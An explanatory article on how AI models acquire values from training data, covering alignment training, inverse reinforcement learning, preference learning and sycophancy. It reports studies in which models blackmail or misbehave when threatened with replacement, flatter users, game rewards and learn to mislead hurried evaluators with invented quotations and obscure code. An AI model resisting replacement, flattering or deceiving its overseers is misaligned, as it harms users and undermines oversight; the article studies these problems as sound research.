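For the first row, the researchers had the model respond to invented scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. For the second, they generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaves well in both sets, but in the second it is more likely to explain its choice in terms of its values. The results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 responses, so the quantity of data does not explain the difference.

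In the "difficult advice" conversations, the user, rather than the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

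The conversations also helped more on a broader set of alignment tests. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

For the last row, the researchers used fictional stories and documents that discuss the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The stories narrate a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Most had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. This material's advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Story Imprinting* found that human characters in stories can also pass on traits, so developers who write such stories may need to check the human characters as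 well as the AI ones.

### Why reasons change what a model learns

Demonstrations usually fit more than one motive, as the official's bribes did. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations given beforehand can determine which motive a model learns. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

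The researchers then used documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, followed by example conversations. In tests similar to Anthropic's, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. However, one of the models did equally well without the documents when the researchers used far more conversations that included written reasoning.

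The researchers also compared bare rules with rules that came with explanations. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In one model this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

### Pretraining on well-behaved machines

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in this text, then asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. "Article questions" draw on the same material as the documents added to the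 training data, while "textbook questions" draw on other material.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. After assistant training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests of ability.

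The experiment gives better evidence than the Claude research that text about AI can cause bad choices, because Tice and colleagues controlled each model's training text. But a model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary text had given the model a bad character. The model may have had no tendency either way on such dilemmas. The low scores after training on text about well-behaved AIs are more informative, because the effect extended to the textbook questions.

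Removing text helped here but made results worse in Maini and colleagues' experiment, which measured whether models refuse harmful requests. A model has to recognise harm to refuse such a request, and it may learn to do that from bad text. The experiment here measured how a model chooses between two described actions, which depends mainly on what the model expects an AI would do.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results from a more capable model. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Documents about well-behaved AIs helped on the original two-choice questions. In more realistic chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs generally helped about as much as those about well-behaved ones, possibly because both kinds made the model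 more aware of the issues. Neither kind made a significant difference on average in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Differences in training may explain part of the conflict with Anthropic's results. OpenAI's model had no safety training after training on the documents, whereas Li, Wichers and colleagues needed both documents and examples of good conduct. Tice and colleagues' documents also describe separate incidents, while Anthropic's set out a whole character and the reasons for its behaviour.

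### Beyond the blackmail test

Success in these tests is narrow evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers behind the original blackmail scenarios, who said they had forced models "into binary choices between failure and harm". Real work usually offers other options, such as raising an objection. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that good answers about described situations may not predict how a model behaves when it can use tools, and cites research in which standard training corrected a misaligned model in chat but not in agentic tasks. Anthropic's tests involve agents, so they are stronger evidence than Tice and colleagues' questions, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations they did not test.

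The tests also mostly concern what an assistant does when somebody threatens to replace it or when misconduct would serve its goal. They don't measure whether it has learned from the people it copied to take bribes or mistreat rude customers. The difficult-advice conversations come closest to that problem because they are about people tempted to break rules. An assistant that can explain to an official why bribery is wrong may be less likely to copy people who take bribes.

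Good early training may not protect a model from bad examples later. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about well-behaved AIs would prevent the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can cause, and found that it did not. A company that fine-tunes a carefully trained assistant on its own staff's transcripts would therefore still have to check those transcripts for bad behaviour.

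## Inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring what a person wanted

An imitator does what it predicts somebody would do, however carefully developers choose its data. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the same recordings to search for a reward function that would explain the behaviour in them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

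Russell introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and the computer scientist Andrew Ng then published three ways of solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought an inferred reward function might help explain how people and animals learn, and that engineers could also give it to a machine that had to do the same task.

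The second use can amount to indirect imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and trains a policy on it. The policy performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by the expert's true reward function, though the algorithm may never find that function. A machine trained this way on the bribe-taking official would do about as well as the official at whatever the official cares about, and it might well take bribes to do so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that an engineer who only wants to copy behaviour can use any reward function that reproduces it. Russell's hopes for the official, however, depend on finding the official's true reward function.

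### From actions back to a reward function

To work backwards from actions, a learner needs a human model. The usual one, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, is

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(β *Q_R*(*s*, *a*)).

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function *R* takes action *a* in situation *s*. *Q_R*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. The function exp turns this total into a positive number, and the sign ∝ means that the learner divides this number by its sum over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions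 is worth 1 more than the other, the person takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

The learner then looks for the reward function *R* that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising Σ log P(*a* | *s*, *R*). Behaviour cloning maximises almost the same sum, but it adjusts the policy directly instead of adjusting a reward function.

In the permit records, the official asked for a bribe in 80 of 100 unwitnessed decisions and 20 of 900 witnessed ones. With only two actions, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value between them. The log odds of asking are log(80/20), or about 1.4, without a witness and log(20/880), or about −3.8, with one. A witness therefore lowers the value of asking by about 5.2/β. A clone would have learned only the two bribery rates, but this learner has inferred that the official badly wants not to be caught,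 so it can predict what will happen if the office installs a camera.

The method cannot determine how strong the official's wants are in absolute terms. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a steady official with mild wants looks exactly like an erratic one with strong wants.

### Two explanations for a bribe

Suppose the learner is considering two reward functions for the official, one that values money for its own sake and one that values the child's schooling, and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. While university fees are due, both predict a bribe in 80% of unwitnessed cases. When the learner sees a bribe, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of a bribe under that hypothesis, then rescaling. Since a bribe is equally likely under both, the learner still puts each at 0.5, even after a thousand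 more bribes.

Then the child wins a scholarship, and in the next unwitnessed case the official asks for nothing. An official who loves money would still ask 80% of the time, so this hypothesis gave an honest decision a probability of 0.2. An official who wanted the money only for the fees has little reason left to ask, so say that the schooling hypothesis gave it 0.9. The probability of the schooling hypothesis is now

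(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

A second honest decision would raise it to about 0.95.

The answer depends on which hypotheses the learner includes. The official may love money but have heard that auditors are coming that month. This explanation also predicts an honest decision with a probability of about 0.9. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the schooling hypothesis has a probability of only 0.45 after the first honest decision. A learner without the auditor hypothesis would assign a probability of 0.82 to the official having good motives, when it should be undecided.

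### Many reward functions for one record

A huge number of reward functions besides money and schooling fit the official's record. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, if the learner requires only that no other behaviour would have scored higher. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule gives the learner a definite answer, but the answer may not match people's true aims.

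Quanta Magazine describes a simpler case from a laboratory at the University of Texas, where a two-armed robot watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. The robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that spot on the table until it had seen a few more demonstrations.

The same remedy works for many ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function will carry over to new environments, even if it hasn't been fully identified, provided the learner has seen the person act in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever it does something the person would not have wanted, the person demonstrates what it should have done, and the aim is to keep these mistakes few. But an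 employer can't abolish university fees to see what an official does next, so a learner in an office may wait years for a change that reveals what the official wants.

Varied evidence can also limit the damage from a demonstrator who is slightly wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one in every environment. The inferred reward function then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The theory assumes that the expert acts somewhat randomly. If an official asked for a bribe in every unwitnessed case, the learner would know that asking was worth more to the official than not asking, but not how much more.

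### Telling aims from irrationality

New situations are no longer enough to infer what a person wants when the learner does not know how rational the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy. The table applies the paper's main examples to the official.

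| What the official wants | How the official chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what the official does at each moment | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what the official does at each moment | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To keep the child out of university | Plans as ordinary people do, but for the opposite of every aim |

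All four explanations fit everything the official has done and would do in any other situation, so no further observation can rule any of them out. Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler explanations does not help here.

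Any program that fully explains the official must be long enough to generate the official's behaviour. Such a program needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three explanations, so these are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation must also specify which of the official's actions were lapses and how strong each bias is, and people disagree about such things. The fourth explanation is almost the same length as a sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

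Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, provided that the programming language is not designed to make them long. But they give only informal reasons for thinking that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call that step a conjecture.

They also describe a poker game between Alice and Bob, in which Alice has a strong hand and can call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and here the two reward functions are exact opposites. She calls, either because she wants the money and the odds favour her, or because she wants Bob to win and his confident manner has convinced her that he will. An observer could tell which motive she has by looking inside her head, or by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the second method already relies on many assumptions about people.

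They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wanted. The result therefore doesn't rule out machines that infer aims well, but it supports the science-fiction writer's doubt that behaviour can be the ultimate source of information on preferences, because somebody has to give the machine its first assumptions.

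An obvious assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the two explanations in which the official always acts against his or her own wants. It leaves the official who wants nothing, and so can never fall short, and the official who wants to do exactly what he or she does, and so never makes a mistake. To exclude these, a designer would also have to assume that people do want things, and that they mostly care about outcomes, such as money or a degree, rather than particular actions, such as asking one applicant for $50 on a Tuesday.

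### Weakness that looks like desire

A learner that relies too heavily on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want will treat their failures as choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but the smoker makes the same one every day, so the learner infers that the smoker wants to smoke.

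Skalse and Abate give a worked example about a gym. Many psychologists think that people discount the future hyperbolically, which in the simplest version means that a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home, so they buy the membership. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. To explain this behaviour as a sensible plan, a learner that assumes consistent preferences would have to infer that the person gets something out of the payment itself.

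Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with the correct discounting formula and unlimited data on such a person's behaviour generally cannot infer the reward function precisely enough to work out what the person would do with consistent preferences. The proof covers behaviour in only one environment, so it does not establish how much observing the person in varied situations would help.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency together. In one test, a simulated person went out to eat three times and ended up at a doughnut shop twice. The other time, the person took a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59,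 and 54% of 50 human judges also chose the café.

Those are narrow majorities, and the human judges were guessing as well. The method also assumes that the reward before discounting is the person's true preference, which is a normative choice. By this standard, someone who raids the fridge at midnight really wants to leave the food alone, and a helpful machine would favour what they want at breakfast over what they want at midnight. That seems right for smoking, but deciding which preference should count is a value judgement that researchers cannot infer from the recordings.

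### When the learner assumes the wrong weakness

A model of the wrong bias can be as misleading as no model of bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, writes through the night and misses the deadline. A learner that assumed the student was short-sighted might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

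The learner can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no real way to judge the cheaper of two products. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a wrong assumption about the options moves the learner's estimate towards the opposite of the true reward function. If no bank would lend to the permit official, a learner that assumes a loan was available will conclude that the official prefers extortion to borrowing.

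Missing records cause similar errors. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) notes that a doctor's sound decision can look poor if the data leave out something the doctor saw. Its method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. This gives an analyst some idea of whether missing information could explain the apparent mistakes. People's behaviour also changes as they learn a job, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's policy stays fixed.

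No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors in it grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. When actions can vary continuously, there are always tiny errors in the model that produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. But constructing them means changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under a further assumption,

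expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the human model.

The error in the human model is the average gap between how the person behaves and how the model predicts a person with the true aims would behave. The number *c* measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the inferred reward moves away from its best value. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the right-hand side. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did little harm in simulated tasks and in a moon-landing game with recordings of real players.

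This is good news for researchers who want to build better human models, but the theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the data never do, so the theorem doesn't resolve their objection.

A known bias can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with two prizes beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever prize is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the better prize, and a learner that knows about the optimism can tell which prize that is.

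### Learning the bias, or asking

Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues used a neural network to learn the planner from data. Without further help, the network could not have distinguished a person who pursues a goal well from one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. In some experiments, they therefore trained it first on tasks where the demonstrator's goal was given, so that it could learn how the demonstrator pursued goals. In others, they started from the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly rational.

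Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss in performance was much larger than the gain from learning the planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a learner would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

A machine can also ask for more demonstrations, as the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does when it finds aspects of a task that a person neglected in the first ones. The new demonstrations concentrate on those aspects, and the robot treats each set as reliable only about what the person was attending to at the time. For example, someone who carries a cup of coffee carefully but forgets about the laptop underneath has not shown that they want to spill coffee on it.

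The learner can also weigh speech and regret as evidence, as it weighed the scholarship. Suppose that an official who took bribes for the child's sake would say so with a probability of 0.9, and one who simply loves money would say the same with a probability of 0.6. Hearing this explanation raises the probability of the schooling hypothesis from 0.5 to only 0.6. Regret is stronger evidence when the person gives something up to act on it. A smoker who pays for a course to quit gives better evidence than one who apologises to a doctor, and an official who repays an applicant gives better evidence than one who apologises in court.

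### Learning from ranked attempts

Another way to separate aims from mistakes is to tell the learner which attempts went better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) observe that most methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a learner taught by someone bad at the task ends up bad at it too. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

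A neural network gives each moment of a recording a reward, and adding these up gives a total *J* for the recording. The model's probability that recording *B* is better than recording *A* is

exp *J*(*B*) / (exp *J*(*A*) + exp *J*(*B*)).

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the ranking. A second system then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the inferred reward. If the demonstrator gets further along a track in the higher-ranked recordings, the network learns to reward distance, and the second system can go further than the demonstrator did in any of them.

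Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations for most of them. The demonstrators were AI players at early stages of training, and the researchers hid the score from the learner. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the average scores of T-REX and a behaviour-cloning method.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
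| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored zero in the eighth, Hero. In Q*bert, the inferred reward matched the real score poorly, but the system found a trick that no demonstration contained. It repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened to earn many points. Hero shows that pursuing a poorly inferred reward can also lead to a bad score.

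Using recordings of human beginners, ranked by their true scores, T-REX clearly beat the best beginner in three of five games. Paid workers who watched videos of the AI players' demonstrations ranked only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games when it used their rankings.

For a mistaken demonstrator such as the losing Go player, this is close to what Russell hoped for, since the machine learns the aim without the blunders. It works because a ranking contains information that the demonstrations lack. If an inspector ranks the permit official's honest days first, the machine will learn to value honesty, but from the inspector. If the office ranks the days by the number of permits issued, bribes that speed things up will raise a day's rank.

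Brown and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice. In simulated robot tasks, this worked about as well on most tests. But if an official mainly got better at hiding bribes over the years, the same assumption would produce a reward for concealment.

### What the machine does with the answer

Even if a machine infers the right reward function, its engineers may not want it to maximise that function as its own. Doing so works in an Atari game, where the machine takes the demonstrator's place and plays for the same points. But a kitchen robot that adopted its owner's reward for drinking coffee would try to get the coffee for itself. Russell calls this the obvious flaw in the idea that a robot should learn a human's reward function and then behave according to it.

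More data cannot correct the flaw, because the robot has made no mistake about the person. The flaw arises because the robot adopts an indexical goal, one tied to whoever holds it. Russell thinks this is easy to fix by giving the machine the human's payoff instead of its own, as assistance games do.

That repair does not help when the person is malicious. Suppose we have a swindler's letters, ranked by how much money each brought in. An imitator trained on them would write about as well as the swindler, and would reproduce the clumsy sentences that put some victims on their guard. A system like T-REX would learn what the successful letters have in common and could write better ones than the swindler did, whether the money went to the system or to the swindler.

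## Preference-based learning, in which people judge behaviour

T-REX learned from rankings of recorded play, but in most preference-based learning, people compare things the machine has just done, so nobody has to be good at the task. Someone who writes poor letters can often tell which of two letters is better, and someone who takes bribes can still say that officials shouldn't take them.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices and scored the behaviour they didn't watch, so people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human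 time.

### From an imitator to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, brought the method to a general-purpose assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it. In the first of three steps, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

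The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number *r*. The model's probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

T-REX uses the same formula for whole recordings. The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0.88 if A scores 2 points more.

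In the last step, the assistant writes new answers and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the average of

*r*(A) − λ log(π(A) / π₀(A)).

π(A) is the probability that the assistant now gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the imitator gave it. The second term penalises the assistant for moving away from the imitator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model has learned only from answers the imitator was likely to give, so its scores for very different text may be worthless.

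Suppose developers start with the clone of the permit official, which asks for a bribe in 80% of unwitnessed cases. They show people two ways of handling the same application, one honest and one with a bribe, and 88 out of 100 people prefer the honest one. An untrained reward model might score the bribe at 0.4 and the honest decision at 0, which implies a 40% chance that a person prefers the honest decision. Training adjusts the scores until the honest decision leads by about 2 points, which raises the predicted chance to 88%.

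The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales them to sum to 1. The imitator's odds of asking for a bribe were 4 to 1. With λ = 1, they fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so the new system asks in 35% of cases. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.25, they fall by a factor of exp(8), and it asks about once in 750 cases. Weakening the penalty reduces bribe requests further because the penalty keeps the new system close to everything the imitator learned, including asking for bribes.

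### Judging other people's vices

Preference-based learning works because people who don't take bribes can judge bribery, and because even an official who takes bribes gains nothing when a stranger takes one. People judge conduct they only watch more strictly than their own. For example, a liar comparing two answers about a used car may well give a lower rating to the one that hides the rust.

Pooling judgements also reduces the influence of a minority's bad taste. If one rater in ten always prefers the crueller answer and the others always reject it, the cruel answer scores about 2.2 points less, and optimisation makes it rarer than one in ten. If one demonstrator in ten were cruel, a clone that samples its actions would reproduce that cruelty at its original rate. But if most raters share a vice, optimisation makes it more common than it was among the demonstrators.

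The instructions given to raters also affect what a reward model learns. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because doing otherwise required difficult decisions that they left for later. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained under the first rule can learn to favour competent answers to a swindler's requests even though none of the raters is a swindler.

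### What preference training added

In about 73% of comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the version trained only on demonstrations. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the gain extended beyond the small team that had produced it, although contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. The researchers said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

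Developers have since changed who does the judging. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, notes that some widely used preference datasets rely on human raters and others on language models. Some methods also skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, regard such methods as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the three steps above.)

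Written principles can introduce biases of their own. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) searched for values that might lead an AI judge to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained one small model with judging instructions that emphasised these values and another with instructions that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the second. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

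### Raters who like to be agreed with

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users and endorse their views. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When an online community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

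Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants considered both kinds of model equally objective. If people like these supplied the ratings, they would teach a reward model to score flattery highly without realising it.

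Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes an assistant more sycophantic. Suppose a user states something false, the imitator agrees half the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 62 to 38. The reward gap is then 0.5, and with λ = 0.25, training amplifies the raters' mild preference so that the assistant agrees 88% of the time.

They tested how often real reward models have such a gap by taking questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and generating 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement with false claims to stop the increase. This requires a reliable detector of agreement,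 which is hard to build because an answer can endorse a claim merely by what it leaves out.

Human preference data favours agreement less than these results might suggest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but people also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

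| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users, on their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since an assistant ought to agree with a correct claim. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will rate the correction lower. But the three datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the conjecture is right.

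An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed the risk of relying on users' reactions. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the updated model became noticeably sycophantic. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up records what a person likes at that moment, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

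However, most sycophancy may not start in preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through every stage of training and tested each for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

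These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts an increase on some questions and a decrease on others. They also suggest that imitation is a major source of the problem. But many of the demonstrations came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so human raters' taste for flattery may have reached the small models by imitation. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because the larger models' training data is secret.

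### Answers that fool the rater

Raters who want the truth can still reward falsehoods they can't recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The models answered questions about a long passage and wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

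For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgements of that task and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to how their evaluators checked code. The table shows the changes after reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

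| Task and reward | Answers that evaluators approved | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

Actual correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The models learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented quotations, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to insert flaws did no better than chance on these models.

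Nobody in this experiment was malicious, and nobody asked the models to mislead. A model trained to imitate honest but hurried people copies their mistakes, including some that are easy to spot, whereas training on the same people's approval selects for the mistakes they miss. The models had only about seven billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may differ for today's assistants and for raters with better tools. More capable models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are likely to be harder for people to find.

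### When the penalty fails

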